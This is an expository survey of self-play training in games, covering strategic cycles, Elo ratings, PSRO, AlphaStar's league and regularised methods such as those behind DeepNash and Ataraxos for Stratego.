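These strategies often lose on purpose, so the proof does not show that a learner trying to win would run into such a cycle. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), a reviewer also objected that the construction works in almost any game with a sequence of moves. It therefore cannot explain what is special about games that people enjoy.

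#### How many opponents a learner needs

The width affects how large a population training needs. Czarnecki and colleagues start with an idealised game in layers, where every strategy beats all those in the layers below and cycles occur only within a layer. A designer keeps a fixed number of strategies and repeatedly replaces one with a new strategy that beats all the current ones.

A newcomer must beat every current member of the population, so it can't come from a layer below the best member's. If it comes from the same layer, the population gains another of that layer's strategies. Once the population contains the whole layer, the next newcomer must come from a higher one, because no strategy can beat itself. Progress is therefore guaranteed if the population is at least as large as the largest layer at or above its best member's. Plain self-play uses a population of one, so it has this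 guarantee only when each of those layers contains a single strategy.

On this account, a program that starts out strong needs fewer opponents because it starts above the widest part. That would fit AlphaZero's success with plain self-play, since its tree search helps it avoid weak moves. Czarnecki and colleagues calculate that in tic-tac-toe, the cycles their theorem guarantees get shorter quickly as strategies look further ahead. They did not test the idea by training agents with and without search.

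They also acknowledge that a designer cannot easily find out how large the population must be. Measuring the widest layer would mean examining the entire game tree, and anyone who could do that could solve the game directly.

#### Evidence from sampled players

In real games a stronger strategy does not beat every weaker one, so the researchers used a looser version of the layers. They found an equilibrium mixture from a table of results between many players and made the players in that mixture the first cluster. Then they removed those players and repeated the process with the rest. They used the size of each cluster as the width of the game at that level.

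"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" examines roughly 1,000 computer players for each of eight small board games, including Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, and 900 AlphaStar agents for StarCraft II. All nine sets showed the spinning-top shape, in which cycles of players beating one another are most common at middling skill and rarer among the weakest and strongest players. In a simple training simulation on the same data, small populations kept cycling through strategies, while populations above a critical size reached the best players in almost every experiment.

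In the disc game, no population size prevented cycling. In Blotto, the clusters kept growing as players got stronger, and a very small version of poker seemed to behave similarly. Someone designing a poker agent therefore can't count on cycles becoming less important at high levels of play.

It is less clear how far the result extends to full-sized games. The board-game samples included players built to lose, which helped create the narrow bottom of the spinning top. The StarCraft II data cover only the agents that AlphaStar's training produced. Czarnecki and colleagues say that its early agents look as if they were designed to lose, because every later agent trained to beat them.

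A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether a random table of wins and losses would give the same bell shape, and suggested testing random games. Another reviewer complained that the paper hinted at better training methods without demonstrating one. The spinning top is a plausible explanation of why populations help, but it gives designers no number to use.

#### Human chess

In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for the same shape in human games, because computer players may have different styles from people. They drew on more than a billion games from two online chess sites and sampled 120,000 games a month from the larger one, Lichess. The clusters were largest, and three-way cycles most numerous, at ratings between 1300 and 1700. In a training simulation like the earlier one, a population of 50 or more was enough to avoid getting stuck.

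The researchers in this study grouped players by Elo rating and treated each group as one strategy, using the average result between two groups as the result of a match between them. Each group contains both aggressive and cautious players, so the averages hide most of the differences in style that could produce a cycle. Neighbouring groups are also so close in strength that chance may decide which one scores higher, and a few such results can create a cycle in the table.

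Where two groups had played no games against each other, the researchers used Elo's prediction. These predictions are transitive by design, so they add no cycles. Missing matchups are probably most common at very high and very low ratings, where there are fewer players, which could narrow both ends of the shape. The peak at 1300 to 1700 is also where most of the data are.

Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that many players get stuck in this range because they face so many counter-strategies. That is possible, but they didn't follow individual players or separate this effect from the amount of data. The figure of 50 applies to their table of rating groups, not to the number of opponents a chess program needs.

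### What a rising Elo rating can hide

A designer who tracks progress with a single rating can miss a cycle. Suppose each new version wins 76% of its games against the last, which Elo's formula converts into a lead of 200 points. If the designer rates each version only against its predecessor, the first three versions get 0, 200 and 400 points. The formula then predicts that the third beats the first 91% of the time. But if the three form a cycle, the third may instead lose 76% of its games against the first. The next training step can then produce the first policy again, now with a rating of 600.

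If all three versions play one another, they end up with equal ratings, and the false progress disappears. But equal ratings predict that every match is even, when each one has a clear favourite.

Ratings can also change when no policy has changed. In a pool with one copy each of rock, paper and scissors, all three have the same rating. Adding a second copy of scissors gives rock the highest rating, because rock now has another opponent it can beat.

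Garnelo and colleagues argue for judging agents by their exploitability instead. Designers can estimate this well only if they test against varied opponents. Even a policy that beats every test opponent may belong to a cycle that the designer has only partly seen. For example, someone who had seen only rock and paper played would conclude that paper was the better strategy.

### Forgetting and cycles

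A new version can also lose to an old one because its network has lost a skill. A neural network uses the same weights for everything it has learned, so training against new opponents can overwrite what it learned from earlier ones. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*.

Suppose version 20 of a chess program sets a trap in the opening, and version 30 learns to avoid it. If later versions stop setting the trap, training no longer rewards the defence, and version 60 may fall for it again. Version 30 then beats version 20, version 60 beats version 30, and version 20 beats version 60, so the win rates form the same cycle as in rock-paper-scissors.

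The two cases differ in whether one policy could have kept both skills. Version 60 could have kept the defence without changing the rest of its play, but in a single round of rock-paper-scissors, no move beats both rock and paper.

The ten-round game that Hernandez and colleagues used is less clear-cut. A policy that remembers recent rounds can see what a predictable opponent is playing and switch to the move that beats it, so the same policy could beat opponents that always play rock, always play paper or always play scissors. At least some of the losses to older versions may therefore come from forgetting, and the researchers describe the plain self-play runs both as cyclic and as a case of catastrophic forgetting.

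One way to tell forgetting from a true cycle is to keep training the latest version against both the old opponent that beats it and newer ones. If it learns to beat them all, it did not have to lose to the old opponent in order to beat the newer ones. If it fails, the cause may be a true cycle, a network that is too small, or training that was too short. Practice against old opponents can cure forgetting, but it is not enough in a true cycle, where every fixed choice loses to something. The learner then has to mix its choices, as a careful rock-paper-scissors player does by picking each move a third of the time.

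## Training against a growing set of opponents

A learner can find a good mixture by continuing to train against its old opponents. In the methods below, the designer adds each finished policy to a growing set and trains the next one against a *mixture* of the set, drawing one member at random for each game. The finished program is usually a mixture too, and draws one of its policies at the start of each game. The methods differ mainly in how they set the odds of drawing each policy.

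### A uniform mixture of past versions

The simplest rule picks each past version as the opponent with equal probability. Researchers call this *fictitious self-play*, after Brown's fictitious play. In two-player zero-sum games, the equal mixture of past versions approaches an equilibrium if each new version is a best response to the mixture of earlier ones.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the first version always plays rock and the second always plays paper. The third version meets rock half the time and paper half the time, so its best response is also paper. Against one rock and two papers, paper and scissors do equally well. If the fourth version plays scissors, the set is rock, paper, paper, scissors, and an opponent who always plays scissors gains 0.25 per round against it. An opponent's best possible gains after one, two and three versions were 1, 0.5 and 0.33, so the mixture is improving,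 but slowly. Fictitious self-play can change how often each policy is played only by adding another policy, even if it is a copy of one already in the set. Adding a copy is trivial in rock-paper-scissors, but in a complex game it requires a training run.

### Double oracle

The alternative is to calculate the odds. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, trace this idea to an algorithm called *double oracle*, which McMahan and colleagues published in 2003 for planning against an adversary. An "oracle" here is a procedure that finds a best response, and each of the two players has one. The algorithm works as follows:

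1. Start with a few policies for each player.
2. Make a table of how these policies score against one another.
3. Find an equilibrium of the restricted game, in which players can use only the policies in the table.
4. For each player, find a best response to the other's equilibrium mixture, searching all the policies in the full game.
5. If neither player gains by switching, stop. Otherwise, add the new policies and return to step 2.

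When the algorithm stops, it has found an equilibrium of the full game, because neither player can do better against the other's mixture by switching to another policy, even one that was never added to the table. In a finite game it must eventually stop, since each round adds at least one new policy and the number of policies is finite. But it may have to add every policy first, and Bighashdel and colleagues cite a proof that the number of rounds can grow exponentially in some sequential games.

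### Policy-space response oracles

In a game like StarCraft, nobody can calculate an exact best response. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues therefore proposed *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). PSRO uses reinforcement learning to find an approximate best response. The opponents stay frozen while the new policy trains, so the learner's environment follows fixed rules and ordinary reinforcement learning applies. PSRO also estimates the table of scores by simulating games, and it lets the designer choose how to turn the table into a mixture.

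Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to run PSRO by hand, using the equilibrium of the restricted game as the mixture and starting with rock.

| Round | Policies in the set | Equilibrium mixture | Best response in the full game | Its gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | Each a third of the time | No move gains | 0 |

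In round 2, the equilibrium gives rock no weight because paper always does better when these are the only two moves. But PSRO keeps rock in the set, and rock becomes useful again in round 3 because it beats scissors. Against an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors, every move wins, loses and ties equally often, so no response gains an advantage and PSRO stops. A learner that trained only against its latest version would have gone from scissors back to rock.

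#### Which mixture to train against

Lanctot and colleagues show that several older methods are versions of PSRO with different mixtures.

| Where the weight goes | Method |
|---|---|
| The policy still in training | Independent learning (plain self-play if both sides share the policy) |
| The last finished policy | Repeated best response |
| All finished policies equally | Fictitious play |
| An equilibrium of the table | Double oracle |

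While the set is small, an equilibrium mixture may leave out policies that a real opponent would use, so the new policy never practises against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore guarantee every policy in the set a small share of the games.

Exploitability can also stay high for a long time. In the example above, it was 1 until the last round, and Bighashdel and colleagues note that in some games it rises until the last round. A designer who has to stop early may do better with a different mixture of the same policies. After round 2, always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, while an equal mixture of rock and paper has 0.5. Playing rock a third of the time and paper two-thirds lowers it to 0.33, the lowest possible with those two moves. A variant called *anytime PSRO* looks for this least exploitable mixture in each round.

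The choice of mixture also affects comparisons between methods. If researchers judge one set of policies by its equilibrium mixture and another by an equal mixture, the result may reflect the mixtures more than the quality of the policies.

### Choosing opponents by win rate

When every opponent is equally likely to be chosen, a strong learner wastes many games on opponents it almost always beats. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, addressed this in AlphaStar with *prioritised fictitious self-play*. It chooses each opponent with probability proportional to a weight that depends on *x*, the learner's chance of beating that opponent. They used two kinds of weight, shown here for a set of three opponents.

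| Learner's win rate *x* | Share of games with weight (1 − *x*)² | Share of games with weight *x*(1 − *x*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 21% |

The weight (1 − *x*)² is for a strong learner that needs to fix its worst match-ups. Suppose a learner beats 99 opponents 90% of the time and always loses to the hundredth. If every opponent is equally likely to be chosen, the hundredth takes up 1% of the games, so the learner can keep losing to it and still have a high average win rate. With the weight (1 − *x*)², the hundredth takes up about half of the games. The exponent can be any positive number, and a larger one concentrates training more on the hardest opponents.

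A weak learner would then spend most of its time losing to much stronger opponents. The weight *x*(1 − *x*) is instead largest for opponents the learner beats about half the time. This weight is also proportional to the slope of the Elo curve, and so to the strength of the learning signal.

### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build bases and command armies, and they can see only the parts of the map near their own units. Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings. An agent has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and many strategies form cycles in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first.

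Vinyals and colleagues trained 12 agents for 44 days, each on 32 specialised processors. They regularly added frozen copies of the agents to a shared pool, the *league*, which grew to almost 900 players. The 12 agents had three roles.

| Role | Opponents | When it saves a copy | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents (one per race) | 35% current main agents, 50% prioritised draws from all saved players, 15% past main exploiters and old main agents they can no longer beat | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
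| Main exploiters (one per race) | Current main agents, with some games against their earlier versions while the exploiter wins less than 20% | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
| League exploiters (two per race) | Prioritised draws from all saved players | After beating every saved player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% chance after every copy |

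The main agents are the ones the designers ultimately want to use. Main exploiters are trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters are trained to find strategies that no player in the league can beat. A reset returns an exploiter to its starting network, so it can learn to exploit a different weakness instead of getting better at exploiting the last one.

The league resembles PSRO, but it matches agents using their roles and win rates instead of solving for an equilibrium. All 12 agents also learn at the same time.

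#### Human games

All 12 agents started from networks that imitated human players. Vinyals and colleagues first trained these networks on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then on 16,000 winning games by stronger players. Google DeepMind (2019) stresses that the league did not start with agents from earlier experiments.

The later training also used human data. Agents received a penalty when their choices moved away from the imitation network's. Main agents sometimes earned extra reward for following a build order (the first 20 buildings and units) from a randomly chosen human game.

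This was meant to help with exploration. An agent that fights well with ground units will do worse when it first tries aircraft it has not yet learned to use, so reinforcement learning steers it back to ground units. Finding a good air strategy by chance would take a precise series of actions over thousands of steps.

#### Which parts mattered

The researchers tested parts of the system in shorter runs on one map, with Protoss against Protoss. They gave each agent an Elo rating based on games against a fixed group of test opponents. They also measured forgetting, using each agent's lowest win rate against any past version.

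| Opponents during training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions, equal odds | 1,143 | About 70% |
| All past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | About 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Agents trained by plain self-play almost matched the best rating but forgot much more. Training only against past versions protected against forgetting, but produced much weaker agents overall. Mixing the two avoided both problems, so main agents kept playing the current main agents as well as old ones.

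Adding main exploiters to the league raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. However, the 57 test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full system, so the test may favour agents that had trained against similar opponents.

Human data made an even larger difference.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
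| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for moving away from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human build orders | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent's rating ended up below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" program. Longer training might have narrowed the gap, but in these tests a well-chosen set of opponents did not make up for the lack of examples of human play.

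#### Results

The final agents played 30 games per race on StarCraft's official online server, under anonymous accounts, with limits on how fast they could act. They won 25 games as Protoss, 18 as Terran and 18 as Zerg. This put them above 99.8% of ranked human players and in the top league, Grandmaster, for all three races. The networks trained only by imitation had ranked above 84% of players.

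There were also signs that the main agents mostly improved from one version to the next instead of cycling through strategies. Later versions did better against 17 strategies that had not been part of their training, and main exploiters found them harder to beat over time. Vinyals and colleagues also counted rock-paper-scissors cycles across the whole league, including only those in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3,000,000 cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone.

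Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the online games did not test how well a person could exploit an agent by playing it repeatedly. Anonymous opponents who played it once had little chance to study how it played.

### What a smaller team could reproduce

In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tried to train a similar league at the technology company Tencent with far less computing power. Their system generated practice games at 1/73 the speed of AlphaStar's and learned from them at 1/30 the speed. They made the problem easier by using only the Zerg race and one map, and removing the limits on what the agent could see at once.

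The researchers first copied AlphaStar's method with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The agents improved, but in several attempts the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used only a few kinds of unit.

The resets were part of the problem. Giving an exploiter as many steps between resets as in AlphaStar would have taken more than ten days each time. With fewer steps, exploiters never caught up with the main agent, which kept training and pulled further ahead.

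Han and colleagues got around this by giving exploiters a better start. They trained six extra imitation networks, each on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy, and used them as starting points for specialised exploiters. Another kind of exploiter continued training from an earlier exploiter that still won 20% to 50% of its games against the main agent. They also gave the main agent hand-written guidance in a few critical situations, such as which unit to build against a particular enemy unit.

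After 57 days of training on 144 graphics processors, TStarBot-X's agents beat two Master-level players 11–0 and 13–0, and two Grandmasters 7–0 and 4–1. These are strong results, but matches against four invited players are not comparable with an official ranking. The project suggests that the league design alone does not guarantee varied strategies. AlphaStar could run long searches with its exploiters, while TStarBot-X relied more on human knowledge to produce different strategies.

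### What makes a set of opponents diverse

Adding opponents helps only if the learner can learn something new from them. One way to encourage this is to control which policies train against each other. In *rectified Nash response*, which Balduzzi and colleagues tested on Blotto, each policy in the equilibrium mixture trains only against those it beats or ties with. For instance, a policy that is good at beating scissors gets better at beating scissors and does not train to fix its weakness against paper. Each policy therefore becomes more specialised, and the set as a whole can cover more strategies.

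Garnelo and colleagues generalise this idea with *interaction graphs*, diagrams with an arrow from each learner to each opponent it trains against. Three learners that all train against an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors have no clear direction for improvement, but each can specialise if it trains against just one opponent.

Training specialists separately takes a lot of computation, since each has to learn the basics of the game. *Neural population learning* (NeuPL) stores the whole population in one network, so the policies can share basic skills. Bighashdel and colleagues describe an extension that trains the network against random mixtures of its own policies, so that it can later play an approximate best response to any such mixture.

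#### Different behaviour and different results

A designer can also reward new policies directly for being different, but this requires a definition of "different". Bighashdel and colleagues distinguish two kinds:

- *Behavioural diversity* compares the situations policies get into and the actions they choose.
- *Response diversity* compares how well they score against the same opponents.

Two chess programs may prefer different openings yet win and lose against exactly the same opponents, so training against both may add little over training against one. Conversely, two programs may play almost identically except that one falls for a particular trap, which makes their results very different against an opponent who sets it.

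Unusual results are not always useful. A program that loses on purpose to half its opponents has a very distinctive record, but adding it won't make the set harder to exploit. Yao and colleagues (2023), cited by Bighashdel and colleagues, make this criticism of earlier diversity measures. They instead try to widen the range of policies that mixtures of the set can produce, because a wider range can allow a less exploitable mixture.

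### Where the guarantees stop

Double oracle's guarantee depends on finding a better response whenever one exists, but reinforcement learning may miss one. When PSRO stops because training found no improvement, the mixture may be an equilibrium, or training may have been too short. Exploitability measured by training an opponent is therefore only a lower bound, since a better-trained opponent might gain more.

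The guarantee is also most useful in two-player zero-sum games, where the minimax theorem applies. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026), for example, stays within this class. In the corridor game, by contrast, if PSRO started with "left", it would stop immediately at that equilibrium, and its policy would fail with a partner who steps right. With more than two players or partly shared interests, an equilibrium may also be hard to compute. Some variants therefore use *correlated equilibria*, in which a shared signal coordinates the players, as a traffic light does for drivers.

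The amount of computation required limits the method even in suitable games. Every new policy needs its own training run, and nobody knows beforehand how many policies a game will require. The table of scores also grows, because *K* policies for each of *n* players produce *K*ⁿ entries. With ten policies per player, that is 100 entries for two players and 100,000 for five. Lanctot and colleagues proposed a parallel version that trains a fixed number of policies at the same time and does not store the full table. It saves time and memory but follows PSRO less exactly, because the parallel processes work with slightly outdated copies of one another's policies.

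### Recent work on PSRO

Researchers have recently done much work to reduce these requirements. Hongsong Tang and colleagues published a distributed version of PSRO for two-player zero-sum games in 2025. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to remove the need to simulate games for the table, and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to train best responses with less experience.

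*Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses a language model to write policies as human-readable code, instead of training a neural network with reinforcement learning. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) also uses language models, and applies the PSRO loop to a set of programs.

Language models can also help design PSRO itself. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the versions that score well. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rules that choose the mixtures for training and for the final test. It scored candidates by their exploitability in four small games, including versions of poker and liar's dice.

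The search produced a complicated rule that the researchers called SHOR-PSRO. When they removed its parts one at a time, they found that some made no useful difference in new games. They then designed a simpler rule, PM-PSRO, which works like this:

1. Calculate each policy's expected score against the opponents' current mixture.
2. Subtract the average score of all the policies in that player's set.
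3. Add the result to a running total for each policy.
4. Give policies with positive totals weight in proportion to those totals, and give the others none.
5. Repeat, with more repetitions as the set grows, and use the average of the weights as the mixture.

Both rules ranked in the top three on all 18 evaluation games, including the four used in the search. In the 14 new games, the simpler rule typically had about 13% lower exploitability than the rule it came from. People therefore made an important contribution to the final result by working out which parts of the program to keep.

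Li and colleagues report only one run of the search, so it is unclear how often the search would find something useful. They also calculated every best response exactly, which is possible only in small games. In a game like StarCraft, finding a good response takes most of the computation, and a better mixture reduces the number of training runs only if it still helps when the responses are approximate.

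## Making self-play settle through regularisation

Keeping a growing set of opponents takes memory, bookkeeping and many training runs. Another remedy keeps the plain self-play loop but changes the update, adding a steady pull towards a reference way of playing, often random play. This is a form of *regularisation*, the general name for adding terms to a training objective to discourage extreme solutions.

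### Why two learners circle each other

In the penalty kick, let *x* be the goalkeeper's probability of diving left minus the probability of diving right, and let *y* be the same difference for the kicker's shots. The goalkeeper's average score is then *xy*, which the goalkeeper tries to raise and the kicker tries to lower. In equilibrium, both *x* and *y* are zero.

Suppose the goalkeeper favours the left while the kicker shoots at random. The kicker does better by shooting right more often, so *y* becomes negative. The goalkeeper then does better by diving right, and once *x* is negative too, the kicker moves back to the left. The players keep cycling even though each adjusts only one probability and has no collection of strategies to switch between.

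The slope of *xy* is *y* in the *x* direction and *x* in the *y* direction. If both players update at the same moment with step size η, then

*x*′ = *x* + η*y* and *y*′ = *y* − η*x*.

When these are squared and added, the terms containing *xy* cancel, leaving

*x*′² + *y*′² = (1 + η²)(*x*² + *y*²).

With η = 0.1, the squared distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of 1.01 at each step, and after 100 steps the players are 64% further away. A smaller step slows the spiral but cannot reverse it, because 1 + η² is always more than 1. (In the real game the spiral stops growing when it reaches the edge, since a probability cannot exceed 1.)

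Now add a pull towards zero with strength τ:

*x*′ = *x* + η(*y* − τ*x*) and *y*′ = *y* − η(*x* + τ*y*).

The factor becomes (1 − ητ)² + η². With η = 0.1 and τ = 0.5, it is 0.95² + 0.1² = 0.9125, so play settles. After 100 steps, the distance from equilibrium is about 1% of its initial value.

### The average policy and the latest one

An older method lets the players circle, then averages each player's values over all the steps. Because *x* changes by η*y* at every step, the average of *y* over *T* steps equals the total change in *x* divided by η*T*. Suppose the players start at a distance of 0.1 from equilibrium and take 400 steps of size 0.1 with no pull. They end up 0.73 away, but *x* has changed by at most 0.83, so the average of *y* is within 0.83/40, or about 0.02, of zero. The same holds for the average of *x*.

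Fictitious play relies on an average in this way, and so does *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), the standard method for solving poker-like games. In every situation a player can distinguish, CFR tracks each action's regret, which is how much better that action would have done than the actions the player took. It then shifts probability towards the actions with the most regret. In two-player zero-sum games, the average policy approaches an equilibrium. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that neither method guarantees this for the latest policy.

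That is inconvenient with neural networks, because averaging the weights of two networks does not generally give one that behaves like a mixture of them. The designer has to save many versions and draw one for each game, or train another network to imitate the mixture. With *last-iterate convergence*, where the latest policy itself approaches equilibrium, the designer can just keep the final network.

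Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, proved best-iterate convergence for a *policy-gradient* method, which directly raises the probability of choices that led to good results. This means that some version during training, though not necessarily the last, comes close to an equilibrium of the game with the pull included. That equilibrium can differ from an equilibrium of the original game.

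### What the pull is in practice

A real policy π chooses among many actions, and designers usually measure its randomness by its *entropy*:

*H*(π) = −Σ π(*a*) log π(*a*).

Entropy is zero if the policy always takes the same action and highest if it takes every action equally often. An *entropy bonus* adds α*H*(π) to the score that training tries to raise, where α sets the strength of the pull. Alternatively, the designer picks a reference policy ρ and subtracts a penalty, α KL(π, ρ), where

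KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(*a*) log [π(*a*)/ρ(*a*)].

This *KL divergence* is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π moves away from ρ. If ρ takes every action equally often, the penalty and the entropy bonus have the same effect. ρ can also be a policy that imitates human play, as in AlphaStar.

Either version biases the result. Suppose one of two actions is worth 1 point more than the other. The best policy would always take the better action, but with an entropy bonus of strength α = 1, training settles on taking it only 73% of the time. With α = 0.2, this rises to 99.3%. The designer therefore wants the regularisation to be strong at first and weak by the end.

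In the penalty kick, weakening the pull also means taking smaller steps. Suppose the pull is towards both players always choosing left (*x* = *y* = 1), a poor policy for both. The table shows how each step changes the squared distance from the point where the forces balance, and how far that point is from the true equilibrium.

| Strength of pull τ | Factor per step, η = 0.1 | Factor per step, η = 0.01 | Distance of balance point from equilibrium |
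|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9125 | 0.9901 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 1.00003 | 0.9991 | 0.07 |

The weaker pull puts the balance point much closer to equilibrium, but with steps of 0.1 the players no longer reach that point, because the factor is just above 1. With steps of 0.01 they reach it, but slowly.

*Magnetic mirror descent*, which Samuel Sokota and colleagues published in 2023, has a separate term for each of these quantities. If *q*(*a*) is the estimated value of action *a*, the next policy is the one that maximises

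Σ π(*a*)*q*(*a*) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_now).

The last term measures the distance from the current policy π_now, so it limits the size of the step without pulling towards any fixed point.

The other way to remove the bias is to keep the pull strong and move the reference. In the penalty kick with τ = 0.5, the players settle 0.63 from equilibrium when the reference is 1.41 away. If the designer makes that point the new reference and trains again, they settle 0.28 away. Each round of training cuts the squared distance from equilibrium to a fifth of its previous value.

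### Stratego

Stratego is a demanding test because players know so little about each other's pieces. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's rank usually stays hidden until it fights another. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, whereas an opponent in two-player Texas hold'em can have only 1,326 different hands. A player who always bluffed in the same situations would soon become predictable, so good play requires a lot of randomness.

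#### DeepNash

DeepMind's program DeepNash used the moving reference. It added a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, trained until play settled, then made the result the new reference, according to Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego*. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) reported that DeepNash learned the game from scratch to the level of a human expert. DeepMind (2022) said it ranked among the top three players of all time on Gravon, an online Stratego site, without searching ahead during play.

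According to the developers of Ataraxos, a rival program, most players had left Gravon by the time of the test in April 2022, and the final ranking for that year lists only 25. DeepNash won 42 of its 50 counted games on Gravon, against people who did not know that they were playing a program. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

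#### Ataraxos

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) introduced Ataraxos in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*. A revised version, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

Ataraxos learns by playing against its current self. One network arranges the pieces and gets an entropy bonus. Another moves them and is pulled towards a reference policy that picks a movable piece at random and then one of its legal moves at random. The strength of that pull in training round *t* is 0.05/*t*^0.3, which falls from 0.05 to about 0.002 over the run. The learning rate, which helps set the step size, falls by a factor of 20. Sokota and colleagues found that weakening the pull too slowly held back the program's strength. Weakening it too fast brought quick early gains, but the policy then lost its randomness,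 stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

A third network learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos draws several guesses from this network, plays out 1,000 short continuations, and uses the results for one more update in the style of magnetic mirror descent, applied only to the current decision. This search raised its Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218. When the search ran without the penalty for moving away from the trained network's choice, the rating dropped to 1,733, well below the rating without search. The researchers attribute the drop to the search exploiting quirks of Ataraxos's own move network that other opponents did not share.

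Training Ataraxos took 16 high-end graphics processors for a week, plus four more for four days to train the guessing network. Sokota and colleagues put the cost at under $8,000 and estimate that DeepNash's training would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices. The DeepNash estimate depends partly on one of its developers' memory of how long training took. The game counts, 163 million for Ataraxos and about 5.5 billion for DeepNash, are more certain.

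In a 20-game series, Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws. He knew it would not adapt to him, and the games were spread over three weeks so that he could look for weaknesses. Visitors to the 2025 world championship won only 2 of 40 games against it. When 22 saved versions of Ataraxos played one another, later versions generally beat earlier ones, with no sign of the large cycles that Hernandez and colleagues found in repeated rock-paper-scissors.

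DeepNash and Ataraxos have never played each other. When Sokota and colleagues proposed a match, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

### Generals.io

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used a simpler version of this method. In Generals.io, two players expand across a grid, collect troops and try to capture each other's base. They see only the squares next to their own territory, and both move at the same time, every half second.

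The agent used PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Straka and colleagues added an entropy bonus that weakened over time, and based the reward only on winning or losing. An untrained agent playing at random almost never finds a distant base, so they started training with the bases two to six steps apart and gradually moved them further away. They also trained on only the quarter of moves whose results differed most from the network's predictions, which roughly halved the time per training round. The full run took seven days on four graphics processors.

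During a two-month test on the public one-on-one ladder, the agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. Counting some later games, it beat the two highest-rated humans by 189 to 67 and 32 to 18. It also won 22 of 23 games against zero v3, an earlier learned agent that had used human games, extra rewards and a population of three. The one loss came from a connection failure. The result against zero v3 does not isolate the effect of the population, because the two agents also had different networks and amounts of training.

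Straka and colleagues used a running average of the network's weights instead of the latest weights. After each round of training, they updated the average by combining 99.9% of the old average with 0.1% of the new weights. After the first few thousand rounds, the averaged network was stronger than the latest one at every test, by 65 Elo points on average. They suggest that it may retain ways of handling opponents that the latest version no longer meets. Ataraxos used the same kind of average, which varied less between runs. Averaging weights is not the same as averaging policies, but it works here, probably because the networks come from neighbouring points in one run.

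### A comparison with the game-theoretic methods

The success of two large projects does not show how their method compares with the alternatives. Rudolph and colleagues tested this directly, measuring exploitability exactly in five games:

- Liar's Dice, in which each player rolls two five-sided dice in secret and makes claims about all four
- phantom tic-tac-toe, in which players cannot see each other's moves
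- dark hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a 3×3 board, again with hidden moves
- "abrupt" versions of phantom tic-tac-toe and dark hex, in which a player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn.

Each game has between 6 million and 27 million situations that a player can distinguish, compared with 936 in Leduc poker, the game on which most earlier studies had measured exploitability.

They compared three policy-gradient methods (PPO, a variant called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent) with PSRO, a neural version of fictitious play, a neural version of CFR, and DeepNash's training method. For every game and method, they tried 50 combinations of settings, then reran the best five with new random starts. In total, they did 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

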